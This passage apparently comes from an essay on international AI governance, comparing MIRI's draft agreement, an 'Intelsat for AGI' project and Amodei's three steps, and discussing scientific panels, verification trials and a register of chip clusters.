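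Their slowness is a problem. If a yearly report takes six months to write, its evidence is 18 months old just before the next report replaces it. At the four-month doubling time assumed earlier, the newest systems would by then be able to handle tasks about 23 times as long as the systems in the report could. The International AI Safety Report published two shorter updates between its first two editions, which reduces this delay.

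Politics may limit the UN panel more than speed does. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), while Washington opposes any global regulator. American officials may therefore distrust findings that come from the UN, however careful the scientists are. Governments also have no duty to act on either body's work, whereas the Montreal Protocol required its members to act on the work of its expert panels. A future AI treaty could at least require members to reply in writing to the panel's findings, and states without a vote could question the replies at the Global Dialogue.

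### The three plans side by side

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Intelsat for AGI | Amodei's three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe | One project builds AGI, and no single country controls it | Companies and then countries slow the race |
| What a trial could check | Whether investigators find hidden chips | Whether thieves can steal the weights | Whether evaluators find planted breaches |
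| What no trial could check | Whether the halt lasts for decades | Whether the monopoly holds | Whether rivals slow down when it costs them |
| Pilots and stages | Trials of chip checks; six stages without gates | A few founding democracies; Intelsat as precedent | Three steps, the first voluntary |
| Expiry | None, but a review every three years | Meant as a short-term monopoly | Companies can drop the voluntary step |
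| Outside evidence | Mainly American and Chinese agencies | Partner governments | Embedded evaluators |
| Unknown effects | Admitted, with low limits as a precaution | Admitted, as work in progress | The step that gathers information comes first |
| Change that would teach more | Publish yearly tests of small models | Score forecasts before each larger model | Draw lots for early evaluators |

Governments would learn the most in the first year from Amodei's plan, because it starts with a reversible step and lets outsiders notice mistakes, though it also promises the least in that year. The other two proposals would yield most of their evidence only after countries had given up a great deal, so it is more important for their founders to arrange trials beforehand.

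The three plans could share some of these trials. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI could compare a company's report of a training run with its electricity and chip records. Scher and colleagues' inspectors would need the same check. Several democracies could start a version of MacAskill's project that only tests models and guards their weights, and let it train its own models after it had kept a hostile team out for two years. If the project never met that condition, the members would still have a testing laboratory.

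A register of large chip clusters would serve all three. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and its goal is for them to remain able to restrict development if they ever come to believe it has become too dangerous. A government can want that ability without believing that the danger exists today. But the register gets harder to compile each year, because old chips change hands and sales records disappear.
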